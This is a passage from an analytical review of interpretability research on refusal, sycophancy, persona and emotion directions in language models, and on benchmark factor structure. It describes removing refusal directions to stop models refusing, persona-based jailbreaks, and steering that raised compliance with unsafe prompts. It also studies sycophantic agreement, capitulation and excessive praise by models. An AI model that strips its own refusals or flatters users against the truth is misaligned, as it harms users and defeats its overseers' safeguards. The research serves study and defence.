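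Much of that spread disappears after allowing for steering strength. Steering with the direction for questions that treat the model as a person made Gemma refuse 100% of harmful and 66% of harmless requests. The direction for help with crimes gave almost the same result, 98% and 66%, at half the strength. The gradient formula predicts this if the first direction has about half the second's cosine with a shared control. The steering results therefore support a common control over whether Gemma refuses, but they can't show that the representations behind it are the same.

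The reasons Gemma gave for refusing depended on which direction was used to steer it. When Joad and colleagues steered it with the direction for questions that treat it as a person, all of its refusals in a sample of 25 replies cited its limited abilities. With a direction from general safety prompts, all of them cited safety or ethics. The link between direction and reason was weaker in Llama 3 8B. A refusal rate is a single number that doesn't capture these differences, so refusal appears one-dimensional partly because of how it is measured.

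The removal results are harder to interpret because they depend heavily on which prompts are used to compute the direction. In Gemma, removing the direction for any one kind of refusal ended at most 14% of refusals across all kinds. Removing directions computed from ordinary mixtures of kinds ended 43% to 46% on average. Joad and colleagues take the 81% in their summary table as evidence of a shared core, but their detailed results show that this was the best of five runs on specially selected prompts. Two selections from the same safety dataset produced directions that ended 1.8% and 75.8% of refusals. The poor transfer between kinds is therefore only weak evidence that they use separate mechanisms.

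Joad and colleagues also looked for a shared core with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. For each of 11 kinds of refusal, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on accepted harmless ones. About 880 features were in the top 1,000 for all 11 kinds, and others appeared for only one or a few. This supports a many-dimensional representation with a large common part, but 880 probably overstates the size of that part. All the rankings used the same harmless prompts, which makes them more alike. Also, if fewer than 1,000 features distinguished the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, the lists would be filled out with features that showed no difference, and consistent tie-breaking would put the same ones in every list.

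### The change caused by safety training

Instead of comparing prompts, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, compared a model with itself before and after safety training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse a range of jailbreaks and fitted a linear map, Wx + b, from its old activations x to its new ones. They then applied singular value decomposition, the matrix factorisation behind most PCA software, to the change:

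W − I = σ₁u₁v₁′ + σ₂u₂v₂′ + …

Here I is the identity matrix, which on its own would leave the activations unchanged. Each term takes the part of the old activations along vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ and adds the result along uᵢ. The terms are in descending order of σᵢ.

Pan and colleagues measure a component's importance by its share of the sum of the σᵢ². This isn't quite its share of the variance in the actual activation changes. If C is the covariance matrix of the old activations, the variance of the change along uᵢ is σᵢ²vᵢ′Cvᵢ, so a component with a large σᵢ contributes little variance if the old activations hardly vary along vᵢ. The decomposition also leaves out b, the part of the change that doesn't depend on the prompt, much as centring removes a constant difference between contrast pairs.

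With ordinary supervised training, one component accounted for nearly all of the change in each of the first ten layers, by this measure. The number of components needed then rose and peaked around layer 20. In the later layers, the first component predicted refusal about as well as a direction fitted for that purpose. Components extracted from the trained model's own activations did not predict refusal.

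Reblitz-Richardson's results suggest a reason. In OLMo, the refusal direction lies among the 10% of dimensions with the least variance, so PCA on ordinary activations would probably find it late, if at all. PCA might find it earlier on activations from an equal mix of harmful and harmless prompts, because the difference between the two groups adds variance along that direction. Whether refusal appears as the first component therefore depends heavily on which activations, or changes in activations, the researcher analyzes.

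The smaller components in Pan and colleagues' analysis responded to features of particular jailbreaks, such as words that set up a fictional scenario or mentions of ChatGPT in role-play prompts. Removing one of them stopped the model from refusing one type of jailbreak but not the others. Removing the first component of a later layer stopped it from refusing at all. This pattern is consistent with several detectors feeding into one decision, and it is the most direct evidence that a single direction can control refusal even when the model represents refusal in many dimensions.

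Pan and colleagues also found that some components almost perpendicular to the fitted refusal direction predicted refusal nearly as well as that direction did. They infer that refusal occupies a subspace of several dimensions. But they picked the best of 100 components at each layer, and a component can predict refusal because it responds to something common in harmful prompts. Removing the jailbreak component was a better test, since it changed the model's behaviour. However, the training data contained mostly a few known types of jailbreak, and the smaller components may partly reflect those types. Pan and colleagues expect more varied training data to produce more such components.

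## Is sycophancy a single direction?

The most popular definition of language model sycophancy cited in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) is a tendency to match the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. Researchers also use the word for other behaviours, and the subtitle of *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) calls sycophancy "a fragmented construct".

In sycophantic agreement, a model repeats a user's false claim even though it answers correctly when nobody suggests an answer. In capitulation, it drops a correct answer because the user objects. A model can also abandon a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion, which may be neither true nor false. In excessive praise, a model rates the user or their work more highly than they deserve, whether or not it agrees with the user. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2026) reports excessive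 praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies about moral reasoning but only 0.3% of its replies about chemistry.

### Why a sycophancy contrast captures agreement

A typical contrast pair for sycophancy is a user's false claim followed by either a reply that accepts it or a reply that corrects it. The replies differ in honesty, but they also differ in whether they agree with the user. Let a be 1 if the reply agrees and −1 if it disagrees, and let t be 1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false. Suppose the activations at the end of the reply are

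h = aA + tT + atC + noise

Here A is the effect of agreeing, T is the effect of a true claim, and C is the effect of a correct reply, because the product a·t equals 1 when the model accepts a true claim or rejects a false one. If every claim is false, the mean for agreeing replies minus the mean for disagreeing replies is 2(A − C). If A is three times as long as C and perpendicular to it, this difference has a cosine of 0.95 with A. If every claim is true, the difference is 2(A + C), so a researcher who has both results can remove A by subtracting one from the other.

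### Agreement and praise in nine datasets

An earlier study by the same team, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), used both true and false claims. It has nine datasets, one on simple arithmetic and two each on cities, Spanish translations, comparisons of numbers and general claims. Each example pairs a user's claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, with a reply that accepts or rejects it, and some replies add praise. The prompts introduce the user as a professor, so praise for such easy arithmetic is clearly excessive. The researchers kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the prompt contained no claim.

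For each dataset and layer, the researchers computed difference-in-means directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement (accepting a true claim) and praise. At each layer, they stacked the nine directions for each behaviour and took the leading component. In Qwen3-30B, the components for the two kinds of agreement were nearly identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose moderately after layer 30. The praise component's cosine with either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 throughout. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

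The result for praise is good evidence against a single sycophancy feature, which should have given praise and sycophantic agreement similar directions. The result for the two kinds of agreement is easier to misread. If all four combinations of a and t are equally common, contrasting each behaviour with everything else gives directions proportional to A − Q for sycophantic agreement and A + Q for genuine agreement, where Q = T + C. If A and Q are perpendicular, the cosine between these directions is

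(|A|² − |Q|²)/(|A|² + |Q|²)

A cosine of 0.99 means that A is about 14 times as long as Q, and a cosine of 0.07 means that Q is 93% as long as A. The model could therefore keep the same agreement signal in every layer and add a truth signal in later ones. Both directions would still be only 43 degrees from plain agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed the genuine-agreement directions from the activations and could still detect sycophantic agreement in later layers. This also follows from the formula, because A − Q and A + Q are almost perpendicular when A and Q are about equally long.

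In the steering experiments, adding the sycophantic-agreement direction to Qwen3-30B changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged across layers. The side effect, meaning the largest change in either of the other behaviours, averaged 1.0 point. Subtracting the genuine-agreement direction changed genuine agreement by 8.7 points, and adding the praise direction changed praise by 9.3 points, each with a side effect of 0.4 points. Praise was less separate from the other behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, where it changed by 38.8 points with a side effect of 7.9 points.

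A single agreement direction would have given the same results for the two kinds of agreement. Before steering, the model accepted essentially all the true claims (genuine agreement) and almost none of the false ones (sycophantic agreement). Adding that direction could therefore only raise sycophantic agreement, and subtracting it could only lower genuine agreement.

A test on TruthfulQA avoids this problem. The model agreed with misinformation from the user in 49.8% of its replies and with a true claim in 6.2%. Subtracting the sycophantic-agreement direction lowered the first figure by 4.5 points and the second by 0.2. Adding the genuine-agreement direction raised genuine agreement by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9. The effects are small, but they suggest that the two kinds of agreement can be controlled partly separately.

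### Steering against agreement with facts

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) presented both sides of 25 topics to Llama 3 8B and told it to answer as a friend in a casual conversation. On seven topics, the model agreed with whichever side the user took, with an average agreement rate of 93%. For example, it agreed that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. On established facts, the model agreed that the Earth is round but not that it is flat.

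Buchan then computed the difference in mean activations between prompts that led to disagreement and prompts that led to agreement, and added it to the model's activations. Agreement on the seven sycophantic topics fell by 89%, but agreement with true statements also fell, by 14%.

Buchan tested whether the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently by running PCA on each group's activations separately and comparing the subspaces spanned by the leading components. At ten dimensions, the subspaces had an overlap of 0.153, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical, compared with 0.317 for random splits of the same activations. However, the steering direction lay about equally in both subspaces, with a ratio of 0.90 to 0.97 between its two projections. According to Buchan, the model's activations distinguish the two kinds of agreement, but steering along this direction can't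 target one without the other.

The low overlap could be due to topic alone. One group is about subjects such as pets and hot drinks, the other is about subjects such as vaccines and the moon landing, and a random split mixes them. Buchan also recorded the activations before the model started its reply, and repeated trials differed only in how that reply was randomly sampled. The activations for a given prompt should therefore be the same every time, so the components describe differences between prompts. Random splits that kept all the prompts on a topic together would be a fairer baseline.

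Buchan rejects the possibility that steering pushed all statements equally towards disagreement, because the two groups started from similar agreement rates of 93% and 96% but fell by very different amounts. However, similar rates near 100% can hide large differences in confidence. Suppose steering lowers the log-odds of agreement by 5 for every statement. A rate of 93% would then fall to 8%, and a rate of 99.9% to 87%. These are relative reductions of 91% and 13%, close to what Buchan found. A uniform push is still possible, and measuring the log-odds directly would test it.

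Either way, steering with a direction built from agreement and disagreement will probably make a model less likely to agree with true statements. The harm may be greatest where there is little sycophancy to remove. With a neutral prompt instead of the friendly one, agreement on the sycophantic topics was only 5% before steering, and steering at half the strength cut agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%. Comparing sycophantic with genuine agreement on matched topics would give a safer direction.

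The shared element may be broader than agreement. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added a claim to factual questions and attributed it either to the user or to a reliable source, such as a textbook. The model had previously got half the questions wrong, and for those the claim was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the source's 27%, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Prompts against sycophancy lowered both rates, as did steering in the two open models. The reductions in the two rates correlated at 0.87 across the frontier models and 0.90 across the open ones.

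Shapira and colleagues also set 1,000 weights in each open model to zero, choosing them only for their role in sycophancy. This also made the models less responsive to reliable sources, including when the sources were right. When the researchers instead chose weights for their role in responding to reliable sources, about a third matched the sycophancy set. Repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples gave a higher overlap of 70–85%, so the two behaviours share only some of their weights.

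### A failed search for a capitulation direction

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked two small models trivia questions, objected to each answer in one of four scripted ways, and asked again. Qwen2.5-1.5B switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 41.8% of cases, and Llama-3.2-1B in 43.1%. The researchers recorded the activations just before the second answer. For each question on which a model switched after some objections but not others, they took the difference between the mean activations for the two outcomes, then averaged these differences across questions.

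They set several tests for the resulting direction. It had to separate the outcomes on questions that weren't used to compute it, because the cases for any one question are nearly identical. Its AUROC had to exceed the average from 20 runs with shuffled labels by two standard deviations, and also reach 0.70, a threshold they had set in advance. As a positive control, the same procedure had to detect whether the prompt contained an objection. They would run a causal test, removing the direction from the activations, only if it passed.

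| Test | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the questions used to compute the direction | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| AUROC on held-out questions | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Bar fixed in advance | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| AUROC of the positive control | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Qwen's direction narrowly passed the shuffling test but fell short of the 0.70 threshold, and Llama's failed both, so Aamir and Bin Adil didn't run the causal test. Qwen's pass may be luck, because its score of 0.582 is the best from 28 layers. The shuffled runs averaged 0.504, which suggests that the best layer wasn't also picked for each of them.

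The study's results are a strong reason to test on held-out questions. In a pilot with 52 cases, the direction scored 0.814 on its own data but 0.53 on held-out questions, so a researcher who reported only the first score would have claimed to have found a capitulation direction.

The failure is weaker evidence that no such direction exists. Suppose the true direction separates the outcomes with an AUROC of 0.76, and the remaining variation is spread evenly over Qwen's 1,536 dimensions. With 48 usable questions, as in the Qwen data, and two cases of each outcome per question, the estimated direction would have a cosine of only about 0.17 with the true one and an AUROC of about 0.55. If that variation were confined to 100 dimensions, the AUROC would be about 0.66, still below the threshold. The positive control doesn't settle this, because it is far easier to detect an objection in the prompt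 than to predict whether the model will give in. A direction could also change behaviour when added strongly even if its natural variation predicts little.

### Where steering reduces sycophancy

Other researchers have found directions that work for steering sycophancy. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied capitulation in two slightly larger models by training linear probes on different parts of each network and steering along the probes' directions. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, measured how often models chose the user's side on philosophical questions. They compared ready-made vectors for roles such as "Skeptic" with a targeted sycophancy vector, the difference between mean activations for sycophantic and honest answers. The table gives changes in the sycophancy rate in percentage points,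 next to the average change from random vectors in the same study.

| Model | Steering direction | Change | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Probes on attention heads | −6.3 | +4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Probes on attention heads | −26.7 | −9.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Targeted sycophancy vector | −8.9 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Skeptic | −9.6 | +3.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Targeted sycophancy vector | −20.9 | −5.3 |
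| Qwen 3 32B | Skeptic | −18.1 | −1.6 |

The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the targeted vector, with cosines below 0.17 in magnitude. Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish separate mechanisms, and the same limitation applies to the refusal studies. Role names were also an unreliable guide to the effect of steering. Steering towards "Scientist" reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen, steering away from it did.

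There is less evidence on correct agreement. Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true and eight false claims, and it answered all 16 correctly when steered with either the targeted or the Skeptic vector. But if steering made the model reject 14% of true claims, matching the drop in Buchan's experiment, it would still accept all eight about 30% of the time.

The results from Genadi and colleagues are more reassuring, though they have to be calculated from the accuracy figures. When the user objected to a wrong answer, Gemma corrected it about 24% of the time before steering and 39% after. For Llama, the figures were about 25% and 22%. Steering made Llama much less likely to abandon correct answers and only slightly less likely to correct wrong ones.

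Steering can also affect other safety behaviour. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. Subtracting the sycophancy vector while three models wrote their replies brought their sycophancy scores below 6%, and the replies stayed coherent. The researchers also tried adding the vector during training on sycophantic examples, so that training would push the model less towards the trait, and removing it afterwards. This only partly worked, leaving scores between 27.9% and 76.4%. It also changed how often the models complied with harmful requests, and whether compliance rose or fell depended on the model and the test. On one test, Qwen2.5-14B's compliance with unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues didn't measure correct agreement.

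### Definitions, model size or method?

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions, since a direction for praise needn't affect agreement. But models can differ even when the definitions are the same. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving way on facts with giving way on opinions. In Gemma 3 12B, the steering vectors for the two behaviours had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each worked about as well on the other behaviour as on its own. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity was −0.11, and each vector worked much better on its own behaviour. Applying the two vectors separately reduced Llama's opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a combined vector.

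Model size might explain the failure in the two small models, but none of these studies ran the same capitulation test on small and large models of one family. The evidence better supports a difference in method, especially in when researchers read the activations. Baez and colleagues read them after the reply, and their probes detected sycophancy with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98. A classifier that used only word frequencies in the replies scored 0.84 to 0.97, so the probes may mostly have picked up phrases such as "You're right". Aamir and Bin Adil read the activations before the reply and compared outcomes on the same question, which removes wording and topic as cues. Their weak result is therefore compatible with strong detection after the reply.

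The effect of steering also depends on which part of the network is steered. In Gemma 3 4B, probes on the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs, detected capitulation with 99.6% accuracy. But steering along a probe direction there barely changed the capitulation rate, from 40.7% to 41.2%, while steering the attention heads lowered it to 34.4%.

PCA would often miss sycophancy. In the final layer of Gemma 3 12B, Baez and colleagues found that the direction that best separated sycophantic replies from others accounted for 0.1% of the variance, while the largest component of what remained accounted for 46.6%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the separating direction accounted for 84.7%, so PC1 would lie close to it. A single outlying dimension could also explain a share that large.

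## Does the first component of persona space measure how Assistant-like a model is?

A chat model normally answers as a helpful AI assistant, but it can also play a pirate, a therapist or a ghost. Researchers call these characters personas. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher et al., 2026) ran PCA on activations from hundreds of personas and concluded that the first component (PC1) roughly measures how close a persona is to the model's default Assistant persona.

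### From 275 roles to a component

Lu and colleagues studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to generate 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and leviathan, with five prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge model then sorted the replies into those that fully played the role, those that showed some of the role but still identified as an AI, and those that didn't play it.

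Lu and colleagues discarded the third group of replies. For each role, they averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens of the replies in each of the first two groups, so one role could yield two vectors. They then subtracted the overall mean and ran PCA on 377 to 463 role vectors, depending on the model.

Explaining 70% of the variance took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. That is few for models with thousands of activation dimensions, but every role answered the same questions, so averaging had already removed most of the variation in subject matter. On 18,777 replies from ordinary chats, the components of persona space explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the activation variance.

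Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant are at one end of PC1, and roles such as bard, ghost and trickster are at the other. The roles' loadings on PC1 correlate above 0.92 between every pair of models. Later components are less similar across models. In Qwen and Llama, PC2 seems to run from collective beings, such as a swarm, to individuals, but in Gemma it seems to run from informal to systematic roles.

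The best evidence for the name comes from the models' default replies, which weren't among the role vectors. Lu and colleagues projected the average default activation onto the first ten components. On PC1 it lay 3% of the way in from one end of the range covered by the roles. On the other nine it lay between 27% and 50% of the way in.

### PC1 and the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues call PC1 an "Assistant Axis" in their summary, but for most of their experiments they define the axis as the average default activation minus the average of the fully role-playing vectors. This difference in means need not point in the same direction as PC1.

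The cosine between PC1 and the Assistant axis is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer, far more than chance would produce. But a cosine of 0.71 is an angle of 45 degrees, at which PC1 accounts for only half of the axis's squared length. The other half reflects differences between the default and the average role that are separate from the main difference among roles.

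In a fourth model, Llama 3.1 70B, PC1 didn't clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest, and the default activation wasn't at either end. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone repeating the work use the difference in means instead of PC1.

### Steering and drift

Lu and colleagues tested the axis by telling the models to act in professional roles such as lawyer or debugger and asking questions such as "Who are you?" Without steering, Qwen answered as a language model made by Alibaba. When steered away from the Assistant, it claimed a human name and a decade of experience in software, or said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

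Steering towards the Assistant also reduced the success of jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona, which worked 65.3% to 88.5% of the time without steering. Steering along PC1 had similar effects in both tests, as one would expect of any direction only 45 degrees from the axis.

A more demanding comparison uses activation capping, which changes the activations h only when they fall below a threshold τ along a unit-length direction v:

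h ← h − v min(v′h − τ, 0)

If v′h is 3 and τ is 5, the formula adds 2v and brings the reading up to 5. If v′h is already above 5, nothing changes. Capping along the Assistant Axis at several layers cut harmful replies to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four capability tests. The 60% figure is probably somewhat optimistic, since it comes from the best of many combinations of layers and thresholds. Capping along PC1 was less effective in both models tested, so the half of the axis that PC1 misses seems to matter.

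Lu and colleagues also followed the models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The activations stayed near the Assistant end in coding conversations but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. Lu and colleagues call this movement persona drift. Much of it may be the model responding to the user's latest message rather than gradually losing its character. The content of that message predicted 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variance in its change since the previous reply.

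A model's position on the first component has some value as a warning sign. When its first reply lay farther from the Assistant end, the model was more likely to answer a harmful question next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But distance from the Assistant doesn't show which persona the model has taken on. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon gives more harmful answers.

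### An Assistant or a professional writer?

Evaluators and consultants differ from bards and ghosts in writing style as well as character. Lu and colleagues averaged activations over the text of the replies, so PC1 could measure how professional or literary the prose is. The default Assistant would then lie at one end because it writes like a consultant.

Their comparison with a base model, one not yet trained as an assistant, fits this reading well. The first components of base and instruction-trained Gemma had a cosine similarity of 0.93, from which Lu and colleagues infer that the axis probably already exists before that training. But the base model processed replies generated by the trained model instead of playing the roles itself, so the result shows that both models represent the differences between those texts in much the same way.

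Steering the base models gives better evidence that they have something like the axis. Lu and colleagues gave them openings such as "My job is to" and steered them with the axis from the trained models. The continuations then described therapists and consultants more often, and a religious or spiritual purpose less often. This suggests that the axis is linked in base models to helpful human professions, which training may later have associated with the AI Assistant.

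Some of the messages that moved models away from the Assistant end of PC1 asked for a particular authorial voice. A model that writes an ironic story on request is still doing an assistant's job, so its low score supports the interpretation that PC1 measures style. The answers to "Who are you?" support Lu and colleagues' interpretation that PC1 measures Assistant-likeness, because a model that introduces itself as a human software developer has changed its identity while still writing ordinary professional prose. PC1 probably measures both. A researcher could separate them by having the default Assistant write gothic verse and a model playing a ghost write audit reports. If PC1 measures Assistant-likeness, the default Assistant should stay at the Assistant end whatever it writes.

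### How the list of roles shapes PC1

PC1 can change with the mix of roles even when the model stays the same. Suppose professional and fantastical roles differ by 4 units along one direction, and all roles also vary from warm to cold along a perpendicular direction with a variance of 2. If half the roles are fantastical, the gap contributes a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 4², or 4, so PC1 runs from professional to fantastical. If only a tenth are, the gap contributes 0.1 × 0.9 × 4², or 1.44, so PC1 runs from warm to cold. The high correlations between Lu and colleagues' three models don't rule this out, because all three received the same roles and questions.

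The judge's sorting may have had a similar effect. Each role can supply at most one vector for fully playing the role and one for still identifying as an AI, so each kind must account for at least 102 of Llama's 377 vectors and 188 of Qwen's 463. The difference between the two kinds adds variance along a direction that separates AI identity from full role-play. "Assistant-like" would be a fair name for that direction, but the variance along it would partly reflect the decision to include both kinds. Repeating the PCA with only the fully role-playing vectors would show how much this matters.

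Lu and colleagues also tried a second list, of 240 character traits. For each trait, they subtracted a model's activations when it was told to suppress the trait from its activations when it was told to express it. PC1 ran from traits like calm and methodical to ones like flippant and mercurial. This supports their reading, although the same model helped write both lists.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) used a different set of 385 trait directions. PC1 explained 37% of the variance and concerned intellectual refinement and competence, while PC2 explained 22% and concerned warmth. The two components resemble the two axes that psychologists found in 1968 from people's judgements of how similar trait words are. Competence fits the Assistant end of Lu and colleagues' trait component, but a researcher who had started with these 385 directions would have had little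 reason to call PC1 an Assistant axis.

A convincing replication would use roles chosen without the Assistant in mind, such as a random sample of occupations and characters from novels. The default activation should again lie at the end of PC1 but not at the end of the other components. PC1 should also predict how often a model in each role identifies as an AI, and do so better than a rating of how formal its replies are.

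### The axis in 31 languages

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the difference-in-means axis for Qwen 3 32B in English and 30 other languages, but didn't test PC1. They translated a random sample of 30 roles and 50 questions from Lu and colleagues' lists, and their English axis had a cosine of 0.964 with the published one. Dropping most of the list therefore changes the axis little, but we can't tell from a random sample of the same roles what axis a different list would give.

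The cosine between the English axis and the axes for the other languages ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. The axes from two separate English runs had a cosine of 0.969. Yoo and colleagues also repeated the Swahili run to check whether noise could explain its low figure, and the two Swahili axes had a cosine of 0.886. If the true English and Swahili directions were identical, noise of this size would lower their cosine only to about √(0.969 × 0.886), or 0.93.

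Languages with a larger share of the web tended to have axes closer to the English one, with a rank correlation of 0.774. The rarer languages' axes came from less data, because the model fully played the role in only 38% of replies in those languages, compared with 82% in the common ones. This doesn't seem to explain the correlation, which was still 0.774 when Yoo and colleagues used all the replies. The way the model splits text into tokens explained only part of the relationship. Translation errors are harder to rule out, because a model did all the translating, no native speakers checked it, and the repeated runs would share any mistakes. Chinese is an exception to the trend, since its axis had a cosine of only 0.621 with the English one despite the language's large share of the web.

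The differences have practical consequences. In all 30 languages, the model's ordinary replies fall below the capping threshold set for English, so the cap would alter even normal behaviour. Steering away from the Assistant along a language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful answers than steering along the English axis. The gap is modest, but so was the total effect of steering, which raised harmful answers from 51.1% to 57.7% at the strongest setting.

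Yoo and colleagues also estimated which words each axis makes the model more likely to produce. In 26 of the 31 languages, the best match at the Assistant end was "recommendations" or "policies". The words at the other end were mostly literary, such as Chinese words for "eternal". We would expect this pattern if the axes measured how Assistant-like the model is, but also if they measured how professional its prose is.

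### What a persona space can show

Philosophers have begun to use persona space to ask what, if anything, in a language model could count as a mind. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) considers three candidates: the model itself, a single conversation, and a persona within a conversation. The case for personas is stronger if a model has a few stable characters than if it can shift gradually between countless variations.

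Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence for a low-dimensional persona space "promising but still limited", since it comes from one study of 275 roles in fairly small open models. Their argument also assumes that the space contains separate regions, which PCA can't establish. To support this, they rely on other findings, such as that models became broadly malicious after training on a narrow harmful task.

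Beckmann and Butlin also ran two small experiments with the Assistant Axis on a conversation in which Qwen comes to claim that it is conscious. In the first, they capped the activations only while the model wrote its replies. The replies stayed near the Assistant end, but the readings on the user's messages were almost the same as without the cap. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user during the user's turns. If so, a reading on the axis describes whoever wrote the text, and a monitor should look only at the model's own words.

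In the second experiment, they shifted the stored activations of the model's earlier replies towards the Assistant and left the transcript unchanged. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten before the change, and a language model ten times out of ten after it. This is good evidence that the axis carries information about identity that the model later uses, although it comes from one model and one conversation.

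### Emotion vectors and human ratings

Lu and colleagues named their components by inspecting the roles at each end. Emotion vectors allow a more independent check of such names, because psychologists have long collected ratings of how pleasant (valence) and how energised (arousal) each emotion is. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) applied an earlier analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the base version of Gemma 2 27B. Hollowell had Claude write 205,200 stories about 171 emotions without naming the emotion. He averaged Gemma's activations for each emotion, subtracted the overall mean, and removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral dialogues.

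PC1 explained 26.7% of the variance. Across the 45 emotions with human pleasantness ratings, it correlated with those ratings at 0.72, so "valence" is a well-supported name for it. The 95% interval was 0.54 to 0.85, which includes the 0.81 reported for Claude. But averaging Gemma's fixed vectors for the words in the stories, before the network does any processing, already gave a correlation of 0.48. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) similarly argues that forbidding the name of an emotion in the Claude study still leaves the vocabulary that goes with it.

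PC2 correlated with arousal at 0.67, but only when the PCA included all 171 emotions. When Hollowell used just the 45 rated emotions, arousal no longer aligned with PC2, so he doesn't count the arousal result as replicated. The second and third components explain similar shares of the variance (13.4% and 11.6%), so changing which emotions are included can mix them.

The checks in other studies vary more in strength. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) uses PC1 of only nine emotion averages as a valence axis, and attributes the axis's success to the fact that valence dominates the variation in emotional text. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports a median correlation of 0.90 between PC1 and valence over 21 combinations of model and data source. But each correlation uses six emotions, and with six points a correlation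 beyond ±0.81 arises by chance about one time in twenty.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found peak correlations with valence of 0.72 to 0.83 in two small models, each with two sets of stories. These are the best values from 31 or 40 layers. In Gemma 4 E4B, with one set of stories, the correlation fell from its peak to near zero within a few layers, even though the overall arrangement of the emotions barely changed. The model probably still represented valence there, but PC1 had moved to something else. The same could happen to a persona component from one layer to the next, which makes Lu and colleagues' comparison of PC1 with the Assistant Axis at every layer a useful precaution.

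## Do benchmark scores share one general factor?

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a table of benchmark scores almost always has a large first component. Researchers disagree about how much structure is left once that component is removed. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors, labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a strong general factor and a weaker one for knowledge and reading. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) ran PCA and named the first three components general, reasoning and programming capability. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues,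 2025) found eight "skills".

The first three studies cover models released before about mid-2024, so they are now mostly of historical interest. But the single large factor also appears in newer data, including the 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for the number of factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
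| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | Three correlated factors, 82% of variance together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then model fit | General factor with 66%, plus one group factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Share of variance | PC1 with nearly 80%, first three with 97% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and an 85% threshold | Eight uncorrelated factors |
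| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Kaiser's rule | PC1 with 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | One factor with 75% |

### Why the counts differ

Finding three factors doesn't rule out a general one. The 27 tasks in Burnell and colleagues' table have a mean correlation of 0.56, so PC1 would explain at least 58% of the variance. Their rotation allowed the three factors to correlate, and the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. Part of the general factor appears in those correlations, as it did when Jolliffe rotated the children's intelligence scores. Maimon and colleagues kept their eight factors uncorrelated, so any general factor in their table had to be spread across the eight.

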